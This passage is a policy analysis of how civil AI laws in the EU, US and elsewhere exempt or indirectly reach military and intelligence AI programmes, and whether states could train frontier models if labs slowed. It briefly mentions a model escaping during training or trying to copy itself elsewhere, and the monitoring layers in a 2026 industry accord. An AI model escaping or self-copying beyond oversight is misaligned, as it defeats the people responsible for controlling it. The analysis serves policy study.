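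US states have little power to apply AI laws to the armed forces or intelligence services. Under the US Constitution federal law is supreme, and the Supreme Court has inferred that states may not regulate the federal government unless Congress consents. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that Maryland could not require the driver of a federal mail truck to have a state licence. Federal contractors have less protection. States can generally apply the same laws to them as to everyone else, but may not single them out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the court struck down a Washington State law that treated contractors at a federal nuclear site less favourably than other employers. So California can require OpenAI to publish a safety framework even though the Pentagon is one of its customers, but the state could not require one from the Pentagon. A law aimed only at the Pentagon's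 suppliers would probably be struck down.

Congress can regulate federal agencies by statute, but it would have to do so clearly. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the presumption that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. This presumption matters for the Sanders and Casar bill because its ban covers any "person or entity".

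The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much of the argument about the bill concerns state laws. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Either version could change companies' obligations, but neither would give states any power over the Pentagon.

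Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. It contains commitments by the companies but creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The accord names no common auditor or standard test. All four layers are inside a company or work for one, so they would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained with its own staff.

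### What a rule attaches to

Much of a law's reach depends on which event or object lawmakers choose to trigger its duties. The table compares four possible triggers.

| What triggers the rule | Example | A company supplies an army | An army trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a product or offering a service | EU AI Act; China's Interim Measures | Outside if the product is only for the military | Outside, since nobody sells anything |
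| Being a developer | California's SB 53 | The company keeps its duties | Outside, since a state cannot regulate the federal government |
| Training above a compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | The training run counts, whoever the customer is | The run would pass the threshold, but other clauses exclude it |
| Exporting a chip | US export controls | No effect on the exporting country's own army | Foreign armies need another source of chips |

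Rules on sales are the easiest for a state programme to avoid, because an army can build and use a model without selling it. Such rules make sense if the aim is to protect consumers, but they apply too late to prevent dangers that arise in the laboratory, such as a model escaping during training.

Rules on developers apply at an earlier stage, and a government agency can in principle be a developer. But SB 53's main duties would not apply to an agency such as an army, because they depend on annual revenue and an army has a budget instead.

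A state programme cannot avoid the computation that a compute threshold measures, because training a model of a given size on a given amount of data takes the same number of operations in a military data centre as in a civilian one. In existing law, however, the threshold only determines which of the developers already covered have extra duties. To cover state programmes, a legislature would have to apply the threshold to everyone, including its own government, and give someone the right to inspect classified data centres.

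Export controls on chips, by contrast, work without the cooperation of the programme they restrict, and a foreign army cannot exempt itself from them. But they do not restrict the country that imposes them, and some restricted chips still get through. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, and that members of Congress pushed in November for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Governments can also control the export of finished models. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, for everyone except US citizens, according to CSIS.

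The bill that Newsom vetoed would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS. A rule on data-centre operators could cover a military project that rented commercial servers, but not one that used the army's own servers.

### One model under the EU Act

Suppose a company in an EU country trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to the public. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, it must write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act also presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the company to test such a model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply even if one of the customers is an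 army.

The company then trains a modified version for its country's army and supplies it to nobody else. If it delivers a complete system for military use, the Act's rules on systems do not apply. It is debatable whether the duties in Articles 53 and 55 still apply to the modified model. The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a model together with the software people need to use it. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, so read literally, the exclusion leaves the duties on models in place. A government lawyer would reply that the reasons for the exclusion apply equally to models, and that the same article protects national powers over security in general terms.

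Guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 give the literal reading some support, because they treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life. On that view, the company might have to consider the army's version when it assesses the risks of the civilian one. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle this.

Next, the army trains the model further on its own classified data, using 10²³ FLOP. It has no duties under the Act at this stage. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times what the army used. Even if the army exceeded it, the duties on models apply to those who place a model on the market, and the army keeps its version to itself.

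That changes if the army lends its system to the police to identify people in a crowd. The police would then have to make sure the system complied with the Act. Constantino and van der Linden think it would probably count as high-risk. It would then have to meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems, once these take effect, and obtain the EU's CE conformity mark. They doubt anyone can guarantee that this will happen.

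A government might also argue that the operation served national security rather than ordinary policing, and lawyers disagree about this too. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. That would not cover most crime. But the same tool may serve both purposes, and *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by the civil-society legal centre ECNL, argues that developers will not distinguish a system for investigating a drug gang from one for investigating a bomb threat.

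Finally, the army trains its own model from scratch with 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold. This is the largest of the four projects and possibly the most dangerous, but it is the only one with no duties under the Act. The army does not sell the model and uses it only for defence, so it owes no documentation, risk assessment or incident reports. Lawyers have little to disagree about here, because the army's own staff do the training and there is no civil provider. If the army hired a company to do the training, the dispute about models and systems would return.

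### Reasons for the exemptions, and objections

The EU's first reason is that its power to legislate is limited, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. ECNL and Constantino and van der Linden both object that this did not require the EU to write such a broad exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about rules requiring telecommunications companies to keep data for security purposes, the court held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it protects national security.

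The objection is stronger for companies than for armies, because the same judgment distinguished measures that oblige companies to handle data from measures that a state carries out directly, which the court left to national law. The ruling therefore supports applying AI rules to a security agency's supplier, but supports applying them to an army's own model much less strongly. The drafting history also suggests that excluding national security was a political choice. ECNL points out that the Commission's original proposal excluded only systems for military purposes, and that member states' governments added national security during negotiations in the Council of the EU.

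Secrecy is another reason for the exemption. Recital 24 refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. An army that published the tests of its targeting software would help its enemies. This is a good reason not to publish the tests, but a weaker reason to have no outside assessment. SB 53 allows companies to redact their reports and to send summaries of internal risks confidentially. A legislature could require a classified assessment and let a few cleared officials read it.

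Recital 24 also treats public international law as the more suitable regime for military AI. The law of armed conflict, found mainly in the Geneva Conventions, requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. These rules apply to all weapons, including those that use AI. Constantino and van der Linden object that enforcement often comes years after a violation, if at all, and that AI makes it harder to determine who was responsible. They also ask whether AI systems can apply concepts such as proportionality.

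The recital's argument works for the use of force, but much less well for the development of general-purpose AI. The law of armed conflict mostly governs what armed forces do in war, while a frontier model is usually trained in peacetime and may pose risks to people who have nothing to do with any conflict. That law doesn't set a threshold of compute above which an army must test a model, or require anyone to report that a model has tried to copy itself elsewhere.

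Much of the criticism concerns surveillance more than loss of control. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an intelligence service whose AI wrongly flags someone in publicly available data, which leads to a warrant, surveillance and a wrongful prosecution. ECNL fears that governments could invoke national security to bring back practices the Act prohibits, such as some kinds of live facial recognition in public places. It also asked what "military purposes" meant and whether they included peacekeeping and disaster relief. Another of its questions was about private companies that develop military systems on their own initiative, and the final text excludes such systems regardless of the type of entity involved.

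Some exempt agencies are still bound by other laws. The Dutch intelligence service, for example, operates under a 2017 statute that requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, and some armed forces have adopted their own rules. Constantino and van der Linden accept that such national laws may provide some of the same protections as the AI Act. But they object that protection then depends on the country, and is likely to be weakest where the intelligence services have the worst record.

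### How civil rules reach armies indirectly

Civil rules can still affect armed forces through the companies that supply them. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that the defence community is wrong to rely on its exemptions. It identifies three ways civil rules could affect defence.

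Civilian rules can affect armed forces even when military use is exempt. For frontier AI, the most important channel is the market. Armies buy general-purpose models from a few large companies, so a rule that changes those models changes what armies can buy. Copyright and privacy law can limit the data available for training, and competition authorities could break up a supplier. Courts are another channel. The law of armed conflict governs operations, but judges interpreting civil law could decide who is liable for an AI system that an army uses outside combat, or restrict uses such as domestic counterterrorism. Compliance also costs money, which someone in the supply chain has to pay. A public register of models could help an enemy work out which model a military tool is based on.

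Cheverton does not regard all of this as harmful. She recommends that armed forces align their technical standards with civil ones, because common standards make it cheaper to adopt civilian products and easier to work with allies. She also suggests using civilian tools to assess risk and safety, for instance where military and civil aircraft with AI on board share airspace. Armed forces can therefore adopt civil safety practices without a law requiring them to.

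Her report describes possible effects but does not measure them. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored it, although the Atlantic Council states that donors do not determine its conclusions. Regardless of who paid for the research, rules on civil AI could plausibly affect military AI, because a company that must test its civil model will usually supply armies with something built on the tested version.

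Greene (2024) makes a similar argument about Europe in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*. He argues that military language models, such as those of the US company Palantir, grew out of commercial systems, so rules that slow commercial AI in Europe will also slow military AI there. He expects large labs to cope with the legal uncertainty and smaller firms to struggle. Greene wrote before the Act took effect and gave no example of a military project it had delayed.

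A government could weaken the indirect effect by adopting his proposed remedy. He recommends that EU countries expand their national research programmes and bring companies into military AI projects from the start, partly because this could help in "circumventing the law's controls". If a company trained a separate model for such a project instead of adapting one it already sold, the army would no longer inherit the testing done on a civil version. But the company would have to pay for a second training run or persuade the government to pay for it.

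## What do military and intelligence programmes build, and how much do they need the companies?

Armed forces used AI long before chatbots existed, mostly small models for single jobs such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs. A state can get involved with frontier models at four levels: it can buy access to a company's model, run a copy on its classified networks, adapt a model with secret data, or train its own. Public evidence of the first three is fairly good for the United States and weaker for other countries. There is no public evidence that any armed force or intelligence service has trained a frontier model from scratch.

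### Buying access

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The strategy aims for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", a phrase quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). One target is to put the companies' newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is a customer in this arrangement, and the companies decide when a new model comes out.

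Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* cites an officer who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force and said that an agent built by his team cut one cyber task in an Army division from 100 hours to 15. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out several steps by itself. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid chatbot. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Both accounts are anecdotes, but they suggest that a military can have a frontier model and still get much less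 out of it than a private user does.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are smaller than their $200 million ceilings suggest. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reports that the Pentagon had committed only roughly $2 million under OpenAI's contract by about March 2026. OpenAI had received more from a separate $3.5 million contract to train staff at Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks.

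The companies supply expertise as well as software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Under the contracts, the four companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they may receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including the headquarters that run operations.

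The Pentagon depends on the companies for expertise as well as for models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says that many military AI systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may not have the data it needs to check how well they work.

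### Running models on classified networks

The most sensitive military work takes place on networks that have no connection to the internet. To use a language model there, someone has to install it on servers inside the network and bring in each new version separately. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, got a model onto its secret network in early 2024, according to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*. Its staff had already tried using AI to summarise meetings and given up, because readers disagreed about what was important. The model on the secret network proved useful for writing code and helping readers find the right part of a document.

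Such use has since become routine. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to use their technology on classified networks (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026). The Pentagon left out Anthropic, whose models it had relied on until a dispute between them over limits on military use.

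The best-known classified use is in Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to automatically find objects in images and video. The software company Palantir now runs it as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and select targets. According to Poulson, the American targeting system in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, ran on Maven, and Anthropic supplied the language model. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification", among other things.

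How much officers relied on the model is not public. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school and killed 120 children. According to Poulson, CNN concluded that the strike was at least partly due to an outdated intelligence record that classified the school as a military target. That kind of mistake can happen without a language model, although faster targeting may leave less time to catch it. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike, and he said he did not know.

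If Amodei could not find out, laws that rely on developers to report incidents, such as California's SB 53, can miss incidents on classified networks, because the company may never hear of them.

The Pentagon has also shown that it can replace a supplier. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September 2026. Vincent quotes him as calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". The replacements came from OpenAI, xAI and other companies, and Michael gave no sign that the government had a comparable model of its own. The episode gives no reason to think the Pentagon could do without the companies altogether.

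Intelligence agencies also seem to use the companies' best models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions June 2026 reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the general public. An executive order that month created a voluntary 30-day procedure for labs to let the government use new models before release. An agency can therefore have a better model than the public has without training one itself.

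### Adapting models with secret data

The simplest way to use secret data leaves the model unchanged. In 2024 the Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot that ran in a government data centre and used an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users could upload documents to it, according to FedTech's *Federal Agencies Experiment with Generative AI While Incorporating Safeguards* (2024). When someone asks a question, the software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model needs no further training, and an administrator can remove a document at any time.

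Fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights. It can make the model refuse less, or teach it military jargon or the format of an intelligence report. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the contract records that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI answered that the clause came from an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Under either account, the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for a model that refused less.

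It would not need to with an open model. Michael has called American open models a priority. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies in the May agreements, work on them. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the military can inspect and modify Nvidia's models for its own purposes. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed.

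Most of what the armed forces develop for themselves is more specialised. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO examined ten. The Russian newspaper AiF summarised these projects, which include:

- sensors for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle that spot and track enemy drones;
- target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels;
- CHAOS, a Special Operations Command system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together;
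- a set of agents for Cyber Command, developed with Johns Hopkins University, that combines data from many sources behind one language model;
- agents that help Marine Corps battalions make decisions when they have lost contact with their commanders;
- software for the Space Force that tries to tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit.

A system that recognises drones needs good images of drones far more than it needs frontier compute, so armies could continue such projects even if every frontier lab closed. The two sets of agents are different, because they presumably become more useful as their underlying models improve, and AiF does not describe the Pentagon as training those models. However, GAO was writing for the public and would not have described a highly secret project.

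### China

The Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces, and the civilian and military sectors to share technology with each other. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Much of what outsiders know about its results comes from procurement notices, in which the army invites bids or announces the winners. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and their institutes won the most contracts, but many went to universities and young private firms.

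When Reuters searched for particular models in October 2025, it found a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. A US official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the army and related organisations, which Reuters could not confirm. The official also claimed that DeepSeek willingly helps the military. The tenders cannot establish this, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and an army contractor can download them without telling the company.

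The records are also limited because a tender shows only what an army unit wanted. The product may never have arrived or may have worked badly. Sellers also have an incentive to put a famous model's name on their product. The army does not publish its most sensitive purchases, so the notices probably overrepresent office software and logistics.

Research papers provide some evidence that militaries adapt companies' models. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. They had built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

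The researchers used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take 6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 10⁸ tokens, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single chip of the kind in the earlier training example could do that in five and a half hours. No compute threshold in current law would cover a training run this small, and export controls would hardly impede it. The resulting model was far less capable than frontier models, but the same method works on better open models.

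There is no public evidence that the Chinese army is training its own frontier model. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing might not want one because the government can already influence private labs through procurement, data rules, model registration, access to compute and Communist Party channels. A lab under direct state control could also lose its best researchers and fall behind. If this account is right, public labs are harder to distinguish from state programmes in China than in the United States, because officials can direct a lab's work without owning it or signing a contract that anyone could later obtain in court.

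### Israel and France

Israel provides the clearest public example of an intelligence service that built a language model on secret data. In March 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, had been training a chatbot on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Commercial models were poor at handling the spoken Arabic dialects in these calls, and the unit had training data for them that no company had. The journalists could not establish whether the model was in use.

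Even this project depended on companies' staff. Some of the people who worked on it were reservists from technology firms, serving after the attack of 7 October 2023. Unit 8200 also stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, until Microsoft cut off part of the unit's service in September 2025.

France's armed forces ministry buys both AI models and hardware from companies, though it can keep its data in France. It has a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French lab, to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. It has also bought Asgard, a classified supercomputer for military AI that is not connected to the internet. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, and Orange, a French telecommunications company, won the contract to supply it.

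| Country | Access to company models | Models on classified networks | Adaptation with military or secret data | Own frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, from several labs | Yes, including in war | Planned in contracts; extent classified | No public evidence |
| China | Tenders name DeepSeek and Qwen | Likely, but poorly documented | Yes, on a small scale in published research | No public evidence |
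| Israel | Yes, including US cloud services | Poorly documented | Yes, on intercepted calls and messages | No public evidence |
| France | Yes, from Mistral | Asgard provides the means | Possible on Asgard; results not public | No public evidence |

### Could a government train a frontier model alone?

No government makes its own AI chips, so none could build a frontier model without any company. But a government might be able to build one without the labs that train such models today. It would need compute, money and staff, some of which are harder to get than others.

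Companies now own most AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 large AI systems and found that the private sector's share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest government machine in the data was El Capitan, which the US Department of Energy uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest company machine at the time. About three quarters of the total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it would not include secret machines.

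El Capitan is still a formidable machine. It has about 44,500 processors, and if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, like the chips in the earlier example, it could complete these training runs:

| Training run | Compute | Time on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 days |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 months |
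| A larger model | 10²⁷ FLOP | 21 months |

These times are optimistic, because engineers designed El Capitan for scientific simulation and a first attempt at a large training run usually goes wrong. Still, the US government already owns a machine that could probably train a very capable model, if the government were willing to interrupt nuclear weapons work. It would need far more compute to keep up with the labs, which also use compute for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

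The energy department is trying to get more computing power. In November 2025, President Trump launched its Genesis Mission by executive order to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and use them to train AI for science. A month earlier, the department had announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At the speed assumed above, which is low for these chips, Solstice could complete the 10²⁷ run in less than ten months.

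Genesis is the closest publicly known thing to a US government frontier AI project. Its declared purpose is scientific discovery, not building a general-purpose model, but the same chips could train one, and the Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The project is not independent of the companies. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to support it.

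A large state could afford to buy AI chips on the scale that companies do. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion. At that rate of $35,000 per chip, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion. That is over four times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four labs, but less than half a percent of a US military budget approaching a trillion dollars a year. Most countries could not afford it so easily, and the price of keeping up rises quickly. Cottier and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

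Staff are probably the hardest to obtain. In the same paper, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, including the value of company shares given to staff. The US government generally cannot pay its specialists much more than about $200,000 a year, and leading labs offer several times that. Security clearances normally require US citizenship, and many of the labs' researchers are foreign nationals. The Pentagon also lacks a clear count of the AI specialists it employs. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon has yet to act on an earlier recommendation to decide who should identify them, and by when.

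A government can get around some of this. Contractors run most of the US national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service does. In wartime a state can appeal to patriotism or call up reservists, as Israel did. It could also take over a lab, along with its chips and staff. The Cairo Review considers outright nationalisation unlikely in the United States except in a crisis, and expects labs to remain private while the government gains more say over what they release and whom they supply. Even after a takeover, the government would depend on the lab, and the takeover would work only as long as the researchers stayed.

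The United Arab Emirates has built a large AI model without an established lab. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the most capable open models. The institute had hired researchers from abroad and rented up to 4,096 chips from Amazon. Training the model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A rich state can therefore pay to build a model that is behind the frontier, at least if a cloud company is willing to rent it the chips.

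On the public evidence, the US government could probably train its own model within a few years of deciding to, though that model would be a year or two behind the best. It would struggle to match the labs without hiring many of their people. China's government has as much authority but fewer advanced chips, and the other countries discussed here are further from being able to train such a model. These estimates of ability are not evidence that any government has tried.

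Much of the evidence that would settle this question is classified. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, $106 billion in fiscal year 2024, but not how agencies divide it. The $3.5 billion for 100,000 chips would be about 3% of that total. The public also doesn't know which models the agencies have fine-tuned, on what data, or how well the resulting models performed. Information about rivals is just as hard to get. In June 2026 a member of the US House of Representatives proposed yearly classified assessments of what adversaries' armed forces can do with AI, in an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026).

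The lack of public evidence for a secret frontier model is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon's behaviour is somewhat better evidence that the Pentagon, at least, doesn't have one. In 2026, in the middle of a war, it spent months replacing one company's model with models from that company's competitors, which would be strange if it had an equally good model of its own. But an intelligence agency with such a model might not have told the Pentagon's buyers, and no similar episode is publicly known from China.

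## If only the public labs slowed down, would state programmes carry on?

Suppose a country limits how fast its AI companies may train new models but does not restrict its armed forces. According to the substitution argument, the state would then do the work itself, using staff, chips, money and models from the companies. On this view, there would be as much dangerous AI as before, and the public would know less about it. The opposing argument is that the Pentagon depends on company models, so if the companies slow down, their military customers get new models later too. Which argument is right depends on the state and on what the limit covers.

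### What could move, and how fast

Model weights would move fastest from the labs to state programmes. Copying a few hundred gigabytes takes hours at most, and company models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks. A state that held the weights could keep fine-tuning them during a slowdown, but it would have to train the next generation itself. Contracts may forbid a lab's own government from fine-tuning the weights, but only good security prevents a foreign state from stealing them. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that Beijing may already be stealing weights from American labs, though this is a suspicion and not a documented theft. Such theft would give Beijing fuller access to the labs' models than the US government has.

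Chips would take longer to reach a state programme. A lab that trains less can use its chips to serve customers instead, and Amazon does not expect to meet demand for computing power this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A government would have to outbid those customers, wait for new chips, or use compulsory powers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Even then, engineers would probably need months to prepare a commercial data centre for classified training.

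Investors who pay for the labs' research would not give that money to the state. A government has to find its own money, usually through an annual budget, though a secret fund or an emergency law could be quicker. A large state could afford the chips, so the delay would come mostly from getting the spending approved and the chips delivered.

Staff would probably be the slowest to move to state programmes, because a slowed lab can give its researchers other work. Anthropic has postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations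 for AI policy*, likewise want companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Researchers who quit because they fear the technology are also unlikely to join a military AI programme.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that algorithms are harder to restrain than chips because outsiders can hardly monitor the research. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes a limit can produce more capable models. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which may have cost $43,000 to train in 2019. An equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, although cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. At this rate, a state programme with a tenth of a lab's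 compute could repeat the lab's current training run in about two and a half years. It would take longer if the labs did less research, because they find many of these improvements.

### When slower companies mean slower armies

The Pentagon's 30-day target for military use runs from a model's public release, so a six-week delay in release would delay military use too. The US government would need a few years to build a replacement, so a slowdown of several months would end before a new state programme had produced anything useful. A slowdown of several years would give the programme time to catch up. The argument that state programmes would replace the public labs is therefore much stronger against long pauses than short ones.

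The effect on state programmes also depends on which activity the rule slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on research, such as a cap on compute, from rules that make labs hold back finished models for testing. A limit on research slows everyone who depends on the lab. A delay in release might affect only the public, because the voluntary procedure of June 2026 lets labs give the government early access to new models. An intelligence agency would then have a longer lead over everyone else. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies only to building a successor, so an army could use the new model for other purposes at once. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

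If American companies slowed down, the Chinese army's progress in AI could slow too, because army units use models from Chinese labs, which learn from American labs. ChinaTalk calls this kind of learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It includes distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), copying proven methods, and buying training data once it gets cheaper.

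ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not learn from American models. If American labs held back their models for another six months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from. But this comparison is between companies, and a Chinese intelligence service that could steal unreleased weights would not have to wait for their release.

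### Three kinds of state and four kinds of limit

A state that only buys models slows down when its suppliers do. If only its domestic suppliers slow down, it can buy from abroad, unless a foreign government blocks the sale, as Washington did with Mythos and Fable. France is close to being such a state, though it could also adapt the models it has.

A state that took over the labs' model weights and data centres would start from the best existing models. The United States and China could probably do this, but both would need the labs' researchers to stay. Such a state would probably make slower progress than the companies had, but that would still be enough to get ahead if the rest of the world had stopped.

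A state with its own lab could continue without a takeover. The United Arab Emirates backs one that works openly, the Institute of Foundation Models. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports an estimate by David Bellamy, a researcher there, that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies stopped and the institute kept its current pace, it would catch up in about six months, assuming it does not depend on copying them. The institute is a public lab in the sense used here, so a civil law could cover it, but a government could move the institute's work into a state programme.

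The reach of a limit depends on how many countries adopt it and whether it has a national security exemption:

| Limit on frontier training | Own state programme | Foreign companies | Foreign state programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, military exempt | Free to continue | Free to continue | Free to continue |
| One country, military covered | Limited | Free to continue | Free to continue |
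| Several countries, military exempt | Free to continue | Limited in those countries | Free to continue |
| Several countries, military covered | Limited | Limited in those countries | Limited in those countries, if others can verify it |

Governments are probably most tempted to replace the companies' work with their own programmes when several countries slow their companies but exempt their armed forces. A state's own model then no longer falls behind commercial ones, so it is more worth building. Every government also knows that the others have the same incentive.

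### The argument of autumn 2026

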